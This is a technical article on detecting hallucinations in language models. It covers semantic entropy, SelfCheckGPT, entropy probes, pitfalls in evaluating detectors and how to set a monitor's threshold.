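The result would be 0 if all ten answers had agreed, and ln 10, or 2.303 nats, if all ten had differed in meaning. For the weighted version, suppose p(s) is 0.9 for each answer in the largest group, 0.6 for each in the middle group and 0.3 for the single remaining answer. The groups add up to 5.4, 1.8 and 0.3, so their probabilities are 0.72, 0.24 and 0.04, and the semantic entropy is 0.708 nats. This is lower than the unweighted score because the model gave the most common answer a higher probability each time.

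The maximum entropy rises with the number of samples, from 1.61 nats for five to 2.71 for fifteen, so a threshold chosen for one number of samples doesn't suit another. Some implementations rescale the entropy. *HalluScan* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, divides it by the logarithm of the number of samples, which puts the example at 0.39 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Small samples also miss rare answers. If a model gives a rival answer a 10% probability, ten samples have a 35% chance of missing it and five have a 59% chance. In a blog post about the *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues nevertheless say that about five samples are plenty. They estimate that the method, including the comparisons, takes roughly ten times as much computation as a single answer.

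### How well it worked in the original study

Farquhar and colleagues tested six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Each model gave one-sentence answers to five sets of 400 questions, which made 30 combinations of task and model. The sets covered trivia, general knowledge, life sciences, real Google searches and arithmetic word problems. The researchers withheld the source passages that come with some of the datasets, because with them the models made too few mistakes to study. For each question, they sampled ten answers to compute the score and one more at a temperature of 0.1, which GPT-4 marked right or wrong against a reference answer.

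| Method | Basis of the score | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | ten answers grouped by meaning | 0.790 |
| P(True) | the model's own probability that its answer is true | 0.698 |
| Naive entropy | ten answers, ungrouped | 0.691 |
| Embedding regression | a classifier trained on the model's internal state | 0.687 |

The P(True) prompt listed the model's sampled answers, followed by a proposed answer, and asked whether that answer was true. It also included up to 20 examples with the correct verdicts, an advantage semantic entropy lacked. Semantic entropy scored between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes, while P(True) improved with size. The discrete version of semantic entropy did about as well as the weighted one, so a builder without access to log-probabilities loses little.

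The most informative comparison is with naive entropy, which uses the same ten answers but doesn't group them by meaning. Grouping them raised AUROC by about ten points, to 0.79. At that level, the score still ranks about one in five pairs of a wrong and a right answer in the wrong order. Farquhar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on how well the method detects confabulations, because the wrong answers also included errors that the models repeated consistently. That is a fair defence of the theory, but a monitor in use has to catch both kinds of error. Any mistakes in GPT-4's marking would also affect the figures.

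Semantic entropy is less useful when the wording can't vary. In medical licensing examinations, the model picks one of several printed options, so a single token gives the answer. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* reports an AUROC of 0.87 for GPT-4o on such questions, using only the probabilities from one pass. The advantage of semantic entropy isn't certain with free text either. In the comparison by Villani and colleagues, semantic entropy and their single-pass score were both in the top group.

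### When the grouping goes wrong

One question in the *Nature* study was when the British broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. LLaMA 2 answered "1 October 1998", and the reference answer was 1998. Farquhar and colleagues print three sampled answers, two with the full date and one with only the year. The full date entails the year, but not vice versa, so the software put them into separate groups and the monitor flagged a correct answer. A two-to-one split has an entropy of 0.64 nats, nearly as much as an even split between two contradictory dates.

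The software can also make the opposite mistake and treat different answers as the same, which hides a confabulation. On a question about which part of the body encephalitis inflames, it treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although only "brain" is correct. Farquhar and colleagues strongly recommend checking real examples before using the method in production. They also say that judging whether two answers match is generally much easier for a model than answering the original question.

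Whether "1998" and "1 October 1998" should match depends on the application. In a quiz they probably should, but in a contract the exact date may matter. Builders using a general-purpose model for the comparison can state the required precision in the prompt, but they can't do this with an NLI model. Different NLI models can also group the same answers differently, so two published results for "semantic entropy" may come from different groupings. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another benchmark, uses RoBERTa-large instead of DeBERTa-large because DeBERTa-large didn't run in its software environment.

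### SelfCheckGPT: is this answer supported?

Semantic entropy measures how much the sampled answers to a question vary in meaning, so it doesn't depend on which answer the user gets. If ten samples fall into groups of 6, 3 and 1, the score is 0.898 nats whichever answer the user sees. A consistency check instead measures how many of the samples support the user's answer. In this example, 40% of the samples disagree with the user's answer if it matches the largest group, and 90% disagree if it matches the smallest.

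The best-known method of this kind comes from Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*. They generate the main answer at a temperature of 0 and 20 more at a temperature of 1, then compare each sentence of the main answer with every sample. They tried five ways of making the comparison:

- The BERTScore version finds the most similar sentence in each sample and measures how close it is.
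- The question-answering version writes multiple-choice questions about the sentence and checks whether the samples lead to the same choices.
- The unigram version counts words across all the samples and the main answer, and scores the sentence by its rarest word.
- The NLI version averages the probability that each sample contradicts the sentence, ignoring the neutral label.
- The prompt version asks a language model whether each sample supports the sentence, and counts "yes" as 0 and "no" as 1.

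With the prompt version, a sentence that 14 of the 20 samples fail to support scores 0.7.

The researchers tested the method on 1,908 sentences from 238 biographical passages, which GPT-3 had written and human annotators had checked for accuracy. They measured AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags. Unlike AUROC, AUC-PR has no fixed chance level, because random flagging scores the share of sentences that are false, which was 73% here.

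| Score | Finding false sentences | Finding true sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | 73.0 | 27.0 |
| Mean negative log-probability under LLaMA 30B | 75.4 | 41.3 |
| Mean negative log-probability under GPT-3 | 83.2 | 54.0 |
| Least likely token under GPT-3 | 87.5 | 50.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, unigram | 85.6 | 58.5 |
| SelfCheckGPT, NLI | 92.5 | 66.1 |
| SelfCheckGPT, prompt | 93.4 | 67.1 |

The NLI and prompt versions clearly beat GPT-3's own probabilities. A second model's probabilities were barely better than chance at finding false sentences, so an open model's probabilities may be a poor way to check a commercial model's text. But the test was easy in one respect, because GPT-3 had invented some of the biographies entirely. When Manakul and colleagues left out the wholly invented passages and looked only for serious errors, the prompt version scored 53.2, against 38.9 for the best method using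 GPT-3's own probabilities and 29.7 for chance.

The passages average eight sentences, so comparing every sentence with each of 20 samples takes about 160 calls to the judging model per passage. Most of these calls are unnecessary, because with 4 samples the correlation between the prompt version's scores and human ratings of whole passages fell only from 0.78 to 0.76. Replacing the samples with the first paragraph of the person's Wikipedia article raised the correlation to 0.86, so when a trustworthy document exists, it is better to check the answer against that document than against other samples.

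### Biographies and mathematics

*SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026), a successor to this study, suggests that the results depend on the subject. With GPT-4o as the judge on the same biographies, the method scored 94.0 for finding false sentences and 74.1 for finding true ones. The researchers then had GPT-4o solve 998 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, five times each. The judge assessed whether the other solutions to a problem supported one chosen at random, and the score for finding correct solutions was only 24.3.

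Muhammed and colleagues conclude that existing methods detect wrong mathematics well but correct mathematics poorly. Much of this contrast arises because most of the solutions were wrong. Only 137 of the 998 were fully correct, so a chance score is 13.7 for finding correct solutions and 86.3 for finding wrong ones. GPT-4o's score of 93.9 for wrong solutions is therefore only 7.6 points above chance, and the unigram version's 85.7 is slightly below it. The choice of judge also matters a lot. GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, scored 57.0 for finding correct solutions to the same problems.

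Comparing whole solutions is a poor test of whether sampled answers agree. Muhammed and colleagues point out that two solutions can share most of their steps but end in different numbers, or share very few steps and end in the same number. For problems with a single final answer, a monitor can extract that answer from each sample and group only the extracted answers.

### Checking long answers claim by claim

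A paragraph contains many statements, and two paragraphs about the same person will rarely entail each other even if every word of both is true. Resampling a sentence at a time doesn't help either. Farquhar and colleagues found that the new sentence might describe the person's family when the original described a profession, which shows uncertainty about the order of the facts rather than the facts themselves. Their solution was to turn each statement back into questions:

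1. A language model splits the paragraph into separate factual claims.
2. For each claim, a language model writes six questions that the claim might answer.
3. The original model answers each question three times, in as few words as possible.
4. The software groups the three answers together with the original claim and computes the discrete semantic entropy of the four.
5. The average over the six questions is the claim's score.

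Including the original claim matters, because otherwise three answers that agree with each other but contradict the claim would score zero.

Farquhar and colleagues also loosened the grouping rule, putting two answers in the same group if either entailed the other and neither contradicted the other. This should group "1998" with "1 October 1998". Because GPT-4 often declined to answer, they also set the score to its maximum if more than half the responses contained phrases such as "not available" or "unknown".

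The researchers tested the procedure on GPT-4's biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. They checked the 150 claims in the biographies by hand and found that 45 were false. Semantic entropy had a higher AUROC than both asking GPT-4 whether a claim was likely to be true and using a version of P(True). The P(True) method did slightly better than semantic entropy once the system was rejecting more than a fifth of the claims, but a test with only 45 false claims from one model is too limited to settle such small differences.

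The method takes a lot of computation. Each claim requires 18 short answers, so a biography with seven claims requires about 126, plus the calls that write the questions. Averaging over the six questions for each claim also weakens the signal. If only one of them is about the invented detail, and all four answers to it differ, that question has an entropy of 1.39 nats but the claim's score is only 0.23. Farquhar and colleagues say that badly aimed questions are the main source of errors.

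*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) describes a version without questions. It samples 25 complete responses to the prompt and uses an NLI model to label each one as entailing the claim, contradicting it or being neutral. The score is the entropy of these labels. The same samples can be used to check every claim in a response. However, the formula has a serious flaw, because the entropy is zero when all 25 samples contradict a claim, just as it is when all 25 support it. Using the share of samples that contradict the claim as the score, as SelfCheckGPT's NLI version does, would catch this case.

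### A test in radiology

Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination Filtering in Radiology Vision-Language Models Using Discrete Semantic Entropy*, applied the method to questions about medical images. They gave GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 a total of 706 images with a question about each, sampled 15 answers per question, and used the same model to group the answers by meaning. A medical student marked the answers and referred uncertain cases to two radiologists. They calculated entropy with base-10 logarithms, so the stricter of their two thresholds, 0.3, equals 0.69 nats. Even this threshold isn't very strict, since a question passes when its 15 answers are split nine to six between two meanings.

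| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all 706 questions | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Questions that passed the filter | 334 | 499 |
| Accuracy on those questions | 76.3% | 68.3% |

(The paper's abstract gives the last figure as 63.8%, but its results for the two datasets add up to 68.3%.)

Most of GPT-4o's accuracy gain of nearly 25 points comes from a change in the mix of questions. Some questions were easy, such as whether a picture is a CT scan or an X-ray. Others asked what was wrong with the patient, and on one set of 125 of these GPT-4o was right only 13.6% of the time. The filter removed 114 of the 125. If the questions that passed had been no easier than others of the same type, accuracy would still have risen to about 69%. So roughly 18 of the 25 points come from avoiding difficult types of question, and 7 come from identifying doubtful answers within a type. A simple rule of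 answering only the questions about the type of scan, the viewing plane and the organ would have done almost as well, with 74% accuracy on the 375 questions left.

With GPT-4.1, the filter failed on the questions that matter most, those about abnormalities. It passed 31 of the 125, and GPT-4.1 had answered only 3 of those 31 correctly. Most or all of the other 28 were confident errors, which more sampling from the same model won't reveal, though a panel of different models might disagree about some of them. GPT-4.1 also generally varied its answers less than GPT-4o, so more of its questions passed the same threshold. In the extreme case, post-training can make a model give the same answer every time, and semantic entropy is then zero whether the answer is right or wrong.

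Wienholt and colleagues put the cost at about $0.72 per question, including $0.61 for entailment checks. They compared every pair of answers in both directions, which takes 210 checks for 15 answers. Comparing each answer only with the first member of each group would take 28 checks when all the answers agree. The whole process took about six seconds with calls run in parallel.

When a question is about an image, a detector can also hide part of the image. *VIHD* (2026) describes a detector that samples one set of answers with the full image and another with some of the visual input masked, then combines the two distributions of meanings before computing the entropy. The second set adds information about how much the answer depends on the image, but it doubles the number of samples.

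### Getting by with fewer samples

The discrete formula gives very coarse scores when there are few samples. One sample always gives zero, and two can only give 0 or 0.69 nats. Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, replace it with a Bayesian estimate, which is the average of all the entropies the model might have, weighted by how plausible each one is given the samples. If there are K possible meanings and meaning j appears c_j times in N samples, the basic version is

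E[H] = ψ(N + Kα + 1) − Σ_j [(c_j + α) / (N + Kα)] × ψ(c_j + α + 1)

Here ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm, and α sets how strongly the estimate is weighted towards an even spread across meanings before any sampling. With two possible meanings and α = 1, two agreeing samples give 0.46 nats and ten agreeing samples give 0.25. The discrete formula gives zero for both, although ten agreeing answers are much better evidence than two.

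In practice K, the number of possible meanings, is unknown, so Ciosek and colleagues use 200 training prompts to estimate how many meanings to expect. They also use the probabilities of the sampled answers. If the model gave one sentence a probability of 0.95, the meaning of that sentence must have a probability of at least 0.95, and with two possible meanings the entropy can't be more than 0.20 nats. The method can therefore give a useful score even from a single sample. It also gives a variance for its entropy estimate, so the monitor can stop sampling early on easy questions and continue on hard ones.

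On average, the method matched the AUROC of earlier estimators with 41% fewer samples. The table shows AUROCs averaged over four of the datasets from the *Nature* study, with a fixed number of samples per question.

| Model | Discrete, 2 samples | Bayesian, 2 samples | Discrete, 5 samples | Bayesian, 5 samples | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.45 |
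| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.73 |

The Bayesian estimate helps a lot with two samples but only a little with five. The table also replicates the original result on newer models, where ordinary semantic entropy still performs well. P(True) performs almost as well on the largest model, which fits the trend Farquhar and colleagues noticed.

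The full method needs the probabilities of the sampled answers, so it won't work with GPT-6.2. The basic formula needs only counts, but Ciosek and colleagues say using the probabilities is key to their good results.

### Predicting semantic entropy from internal states

The option that takes the least compute requires no sampling once the monitor is running. As a model processes text, each layer produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers, for every token. In *Semantic Entropy Probes*, Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from one hidden state whether the semantic entropy would be high or low.

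To train the probe, the researchers record a hidden state while the model answers a question, then sample ten more answers and compute their discrete semantic entropy. They divide the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, using the cut-off that makes the scores within each group as similar as possible. They then train a logistic regression model to predict a question's group from the hidden state. Nobody has to mark answers as right or wrong, so any suitable collection of questions will do. Once trained, the probe adds almost no computation to generating a single answer.

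The probes predicted high semantic entropy with AUROCs between 0.7 and 0.95, depending on the model and task. They also worked, though slightly less well, on the last token of the question, before the model had written anything. A system could therefore send a doubtful question to a search engine without first generating an answer. Some of the highest figures call for caution because one dataset contains many yes-no questions. Answers to these have few possible meanings and so tend to have low semantic entropy, which means a probe can score well just by recognizing this kind of question.

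Kossen and colleagues tested whether the probe responds to real changes in uncertainty by giving Llama 2 7B a passage containing the answer along with each trivia question. The model's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, and its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's predictions also fell, even though it had not been trained on questions with passages.

Because the purpose of predicting entropy is to find wrong answers, the natural alternative is a probe trained directly on whether answers are correct. The two did about equally well on the kinds of question used in training, but the semantic entropy probes were ahead by 2 to 10 points of AUROC on new kinds, depending on the model. Kossen and colleagues suggest that uncertainty is a property of the model, while correctness depends on outside facts, so a correctness probe may learn peculiarities of its training questions. Neither kind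 of probe matched semantic entropy computed from ten samples.

These probes score an answer as a whole, but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites later work by Han and colleagues (2025) that applies linear probes to long texts. These probes all need access to hidden states, so a builder can use them with an open-weight model but not with a commercial model that returns only text.

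## Testing whether the score finds wrong answers

The AUROCs published for these scores come from particular models answering particular questions. A builder needs to know how well a score works on the deployed model and on its own users' questions. A basic test has five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of real questions from the system's logs, and collect the deployed model's answers with the same instructions, documents and temperature that users get. Save the log-probabilities with each answer.
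2. Label each answer as right, wrong or a refusal, without looking at its score.
3. Compute every candidate score on the same answers.
4. Compute some trivial scores as well, such as the number of words in the answer.
5. Compare the AUROCs, with a margin of error for each.

Saving the log-probabilities is important because a label applies to one exact text. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) used a dataset that had human labels but no probabilities. The labels would not have applied to new answers, so they ran the old answers back through the models that had generated them.

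The margin of error depends mostly on the number of wrong answers. If 50 of 500 answers are wrong and the AUROC is 0.75, the true value is between about 0.67 and 0.83 by a standard approximation. Testing four times as many answers would halve that margin. To compare two scores, Agnimo and colleagues redraw the test set at random 1,000 times and use the same draws for both, so that chance in the choice of questions affects both scores alike.

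### Labels from word overlap

Labelling is the step most likely to spoil the test. Many researchers have labelled answers automatically with ROUGE-L, a measure designed for grading summaries. It finds the longest sequence of words that the answer and a reference answer share in the same order, allowing gaps. If that sequence has L words, the usual version of the score is

ROUGE-L = 2L / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

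An answer counts as right if its score reaches a threshold, often 0.3 or 0.5. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of answers that this method misjudges. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." The reference is "1813", so the answer scores 2/(12 + 1) = 0.15 and counts as wrong. Asked about a television season, another model answered "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes". That answer scores 2/(2 + 2) = 0.5 and counts as right. With a threshold of 0.3 and a one-word reference, every answer of six words or more counts as wrong, even if it is correct.

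*The Illusion of Progress* measured how much this matters. Two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answered about 11,600 questions from NQ-Open (real Google searches), TriviaQA (trivia) and SQuAD (questions about Wikipedia passages, here without the passages). The study labelled every answer twice, once by its word overlap with the reference answer (ROUGE-L, with a threshold of 0.3) and once by using GPT-4o mini as a judge to compare its meaning with the reference. On NQ-Open, Mistral's accuracy was 7.8% by word overlap and 39.0% according to the judge.

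The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets. Eigenscore measures how much the model's hidden states vary across sampled answers, and effective rank measures how many dimensions those states fill.

| Score | Llama, word overlap | Llama, AI judge | Mistral, word overlap | Mistral, AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
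| Eigenscore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Effective rank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |

Answer length is the best detector of wrong answers on both models with word-overlap labels, but semantic entropy is best with the judge's labels. Switching to the judge's labels lowered perplexity's score most for Mistral on NQ-Open, from 0.852 to 0.584. The paper calls this a 45.9% drop, but it divides the difference by the new score, and the drop from the old score is 31%. On Llama, both perplexity and semantic entropy did slightly better with the judge's labels.

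Showing the model five sample answers in the prompt makes its replies look more like the references. This removed the gap for perplexity on Llama (0.783 and 0.784), but a large gap remained on Mistral (0.777 and 0.635).

To decide which labels to trust, the researchers had three people mark 200 of Mistral's answers. The judge and word overlap each caught 95.7% of the answers that the people considered wrong. But of the answers that the judge marked wrong, the people agreed on 73.6%, compared with 40.1% for word overlap. The researchers say they chose answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these are not error rates for ordinary answers. But the methods can't have disagreed on all 200, because then exactly one of them would have caught each wrong answer, and the two catch rates would add up to 100%.

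This criticism doesn't apply to the main results for semantic entropy in the *Nature* study, because GPT-4 marked those answers. But *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), which appeared two months after *The Illusion of Progress*, still labels answers by ROUGE-L with a threshold of 0.5. Its detector is built on effective rank, which did far worse under the judge in the table above.

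### How length creates a false result

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, 50 long and 50 short, and half of each kind are right. Length is then unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC is 0.5. Now suppose that grading by word overlap marks every long answer wrong but grades the short ones correctly. Of the 75 answers marked wrong, 50 are long, while all 25 marked right are short, so the measured AUROC of length rises to 0.83.

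Any score that rises with length gets some of this false credit. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that labelling errors can change the ranking of scores when the errors and a score share a cause, such as length. Errors unrelated to the scores only pull each AUROC towards 0.5. If a random 10% of the "right" labels and 10% of the "wrong" labels are mistaken, a true AUROC of 0.80 comes out as 0.74. Every AUROC's distance from 0.5 shrinks by the same proportion, so the best score still ranks first.

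In a crude demonstration, *The Illusion of Progress* repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no information. With four repetitions, the measured AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

It is less clear whether length is still a good detector under better labels. Santilli and colleagues tested eight scores on four models and four datasets, and found that length did well when answers were labelled by word overlap but came last when AI judges labelled them. Length did better in *The Illusion of Progress*. With example answers in the prompt and the judge's labels, the average length of ten sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 on Mistral, compared with 0.732 for semantic entropy and 0.635 for perplexity. On Llama, the AUROC was 0.721 for length, 0.773 for semantic entropy and 0.784 for perplexity.

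The paper suggests that a model tends to elaborate when it is wrong, and that one error leads to more. Refusals may also contribute, because the paper counts them as hallucinations and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is longer than "Paris". Llama refused 692 of the 3,610 NQ-Open questions in this set-up, but Mistral refused only 117, so refusals can't be the main reason in Mistral's case. A test of a fabrication monitor should count refusals separately, since a model that declines to answer has not made anything up.

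In longer text, length does predict errors. Agnimo and colleagues tested 46 uncertainty scores on RAGTruth, the dataset of summaries and other answers based on supplied documents. Among Llama 2 13B's responses, 27% of the shortest fifth contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Length alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty scores. But among responses of similar length, the AUROC of length was only between 0.54 and 0.57. A long summary has more statements that could be wrong, but its length does little to help a monitor tell which long summaries contain errors.

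The same check can make a score look better or worse. Within the five length bands, the probability of the whole answer had AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.75 on Mistral, but was near or below chance on both Llama models. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) also reports its results by answer length. Its detector scores at least 0.955 in each length quartile and 0.865 on the longest tenth of answers. That tenth contains only 31 answers, too few to show whether the detector beats the AI judge that the paper compares it with.

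### Errors of the AI judge

An AI judge is usually the best automatic way to label answers as right or wrong. Santilli and colleagues had four people mark each of 450 answers, and the AI judges' labels matched theirs more closely than word-overlap and text-similarity measures did. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5 agreed with a human marker on 98% to 100% of short answers, depending on the type of question.

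Judges can still differ in how strict they are. In *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification*, Staliūnaitė, Bishop and Vlachos (2026) labelled the same answers with Gemma 2 2B, a small general-purpose model, and AlignScore, a model trained to check whether one text supports another. Gemma accepted "2001" where the reference was "2001 fiscal year", and AlignScore rejected it. Because of differences like this, Qwen3 14B's measured accuracy on one dataset was 53% with one judge and 33% with the other. Changing the judge can affect the labels more than the ranking of uncertainty scores. When Agnimo and colleagues replaced their Llama judge with a Qwen model, it found fewer errors in long answers, but the comparison between uncertainty scores barely changed.

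A more serious problem arises when the same model groups sampled answers for semantic entropy and labels the final answers. If it wrongly treats "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent, the score will be low and it will label the answer "right", so the monitor will appear to have succeeded. Santilli and colleagues warn that such shared errors could inflate the result. Using a judge from a different developer reduces the risk.

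The judges in these studies also had a reference answer to compare with. For real user questions, somebody has to look up the right answers first, or at least supply documents that contain them. Without either, a judge may make the same mistakes as the model it is grading. Before relying on any judge, a builder should have people check a random sample of its labels, including ones that don't look doubtful.

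### Questions with several right answers

Even with perfect labels, high entropy doesn't always indicate a wrong answer, because entropy is also high when a question has several good answers. Goloburda and colleagues measured this effect with 539 sets of three related questions. The first question in each set has one right answer. The second has several, and any of them is acceptable, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out something essential, as in "When was that building constructed?", so the model should ask what the user means. Human annotators checked all the questions, and five models answered them.

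The researchers scored each method by its prediction rejection ratio (PRR). Discarding the answers a method rates most doubtful first should raise the average quality of the rest, and PRR divides this gain by the gain from a perfect ordering. A perfect ordering scores 1 and a random one scores 0.

| Score | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, mixed with unclear questions |
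|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |
| Perplexity | 0.556 | 0.372 | 0.415 |
| Confidence the model states when asked | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 |

Questions with several right answers push the scores up, which causes false alarms. Unclear questions cause the opposite error, missed flags, because the models almost never asked for clarification. GPT-4.1 did not ask for it on any of the 539. The models tended to pick one reading and answer consistently, and their scores on these questions were lower than on ordinary wrong answers.

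The averages combine very different results from different models. On questions with several right answers, semantic entropy's PRR did not fall on Llama 3.1 8B and barely fell on Qwen 2.5 14B. The published figures imply that it fell from about 0.60 to about 0.25 on the two most accurate models, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. This makes sense because a model that gets 90% of the questions right has few errors to find, and most of the variety in its answers is legitimate. The problem is therefore likely to be worse for builders using strong models than in tests on small ones.

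*The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) proves that no formula applied to a model's answer probabilities can reliably distinguish a question with several right answers from one where the model is guessing. Suppose a model gives three answers a probability of one third each, for an entropy of 1.10 nats. If the question asks for one component of the fire triangle (heat, fuel or oxygen), all three answers are right and the distribution is about as good as it could be. If the question has only one right answer among the three, the model is guessing. The probabilities are the same in both cases, so any score computed from them is too.

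Tomov and colleagues show that when a question has exactly one right answer, high entropy guarantees a poor distribution, because the right answer cannot have a high probability. This explains why the scores do well on trivia. On two datasets of questions with several answers, they found that existing methods were close to random. This finding is not directly comparable with the more favorable one from Goloburda and colleagues, because Tomov and colleagues tested whether scores predict the distance between the model's probabilities and the true spread of answers, which they estimated by counting how often facts appear together in text. A monitor only has to predict whether the answer is wrong, and the scores are still somewhat useful for that.

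### Measuring ambiguity separately

Since the probabilities can't separate the two causes, a monitor needs another source of information. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate whether a question is ambiguous, and used its output to adjust the predicted chance of error. For example, "How many levels are there in Pac-Man?" could be answered with 256, the total, or 21, the number before the difficulty stops rising. The model's answer was correct, but their system estimated a 73.8% chance of error when it used semantic entropy alone. Adding the ambiguity estimate lowered that to almost zero.

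For Qwen3 14B, adjusting semantic entropy for estimated ambiguity raised its PRR from 0.421 to 0.513 on AmbigQA, a set of search questions, many of them ambiguous, and from 0.641 to 0.759 on TriviaQA. TriviaQA is meant to be unambiguous, but roughly 16% of its questions are ambiguous. Much of the gain probably comes from something other than ambiguity, because the PRR rose only to 0.471 and 0.673 when the researchers used the true ambiguity labels instead of the classifier's estimates. The classifier draws on other uncertainty scores and on the model's internal state, so its estimates can also contain information about errors. For a system that already combined six uncertainty scores, the same adjustment added only 0.016 on AmbigQA and 0.008 on TriviaQA. Even these gains may be overstated, because the researchers chose their settings on the questions they used for the final results.

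Answering a medical question that leaves out a detail can be dangerous. For example, no one can safely answer "Can I take ibuprofen for pain?" without knowing the patient's history. In *Mind the Ambiguity*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) had an AI model rewrite clear medical exam questions as vague ones, then tested how well different scores distinguished the two versions. Semantic entropy had AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.62 across four models and three datasets, while a probe reading the model's hidden state had AUROCs between 0.89 and 1.00. Using the probe to decide when to ask for clarification raised accuracy on the vague questions by an average of 9.5 percentage points.

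Both results for the probe call for caution. An AI model wrote all the vague questions, so the probe may have learned to recognize that model's style of vagueness. The classifier of Staliūnaitė and colleagues, which was tested on questions people had typed into a search engine, reached only about 0.73. Liu and colleagues also simulated clarification by putting the original clear question back, and they measured accuracy only on vague questions. A system that always asked for clarification would have done at least as well on that test, but it would annoy users whose questions were already clear.

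### From trivia to a deployed assistant

A test on short trivia questions shows whether a score rises when the model hasn't learned a single well-defined fact, but it is little help in choosing a score for other tasks. Agnimo and colleagues ranked their 46 scores on four tasks: short factual questions, long factual texts, answers based on documents, and questions about things that don't exist. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between tasks was 0.09 to 0.13, depending on the model. At 0.1, two scores rank in the same order on both tasks 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

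Changing the model mattered less. With the task fixed, τ was 0.71 for long factual texts and 0.66 for short questions, but only 0.34 for answers based on documents and 0.30 for questions about things that don't exist. So a ranking from another model is a fair starting point for short factual questions but a poor one for summarizing reports. The three models compared are small and date from 2023, so a current model could produce a different ranking.

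Most scores worked on the short questions but were close to chance on average for document-based answers, including summaries. This fits HALT's weak result on news summaries. The AUROC of 0.87 on medical licensing exams comes from multiple-choice questions that supply every detail, unlike the questions patients write. There is less evidence on code, which is included in HALT's benchmark but not in the four tasks above. Tomov and colleagues list code generation among the tasks with many valid outputs, so disagreement between samples should cause false alarms there too. Code answers are easier to label, though, because a builder can run them against tests.

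Few of these studies cover multi-turn conversations, web search or reasoning models. Goloburda and colleagues excluded reasoning models because a long chain of thought can go wrong in ways their methods were not designed for. For an assistant that combines all three, the developer's own testing may be the only relevant evidence.

### What the test report should contain

Someone deciding whether to rely on a monitor should be able to find the following in its test report:

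- The exact model version, instructions and temperature, the dates of the sampled questions, and any questions the testers left out.
- The number of right answers, wrong answers and refusals, and how many questions were unclear or had several right answers.
- The labelling method, including the judge's prompt, and how often people disagreed with it in each direction on a random sample.
- The AUROC of the monitor with its margin of error, next to the AUROC of answer length and of a simple rule based on the type of question. In the radiology study, such a rule would have done almost as well as semantic entropy.
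- Separate AUROCs for each task and each band of answer length, with the number of wrong answers in each.
- Which answers the builders used to choose the score and its settings, and confirmation that the reported results come from other answers.
- The wrong answers with the lowest uncertainty scores, printed in full, so that readers can see how serious the missed errors are.

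## Setting the threshold and choosing what a flag does

AUROC summarizes how well a score performs across all possible thresholds, but a deployed monitor uses only one. Builders can choose it with the same kind of labelled sample they use for testing. The best threshold also depends on what the system does with a flagged answer.

### Three ways to choose

The simplest way to set the threshold is to choose a false-alarm rate, the share of right answers that the monitor flags. For a rate of 10%, the builder sets the threshold so that 10% of right answers score above it. The catch rate is the share of wrong answers that score above the same threshold. Both rates are rough estimates when the samples are small. If the monitor flags 45 of 450 right answers, the true false-alarm rate is probably between 7% and 13%. If it flags 30 of 50 wrong answers, the true catch rate could be from 46% to 74%.

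Another rule weighs the cost of a miss against the cost of a false alarm. Suppose the system declines to answer when the monitor raises a flag. Let V be the value of giving a right answer, M the harm from giving a wrong one, and p the probability that this answer is wrong. Declining is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × V, which means when

p > V / (V + M)

If a wrong answer does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the system should decline to answer whenever the chance of error is above 10%. The rule changes if a flag sends the answer to a reviewer, because the review costs the same whether the answer is right or wrong. A $2 review that would prevent a $40 error is worthwhile when the chance of error is above 2/40, or 5%.

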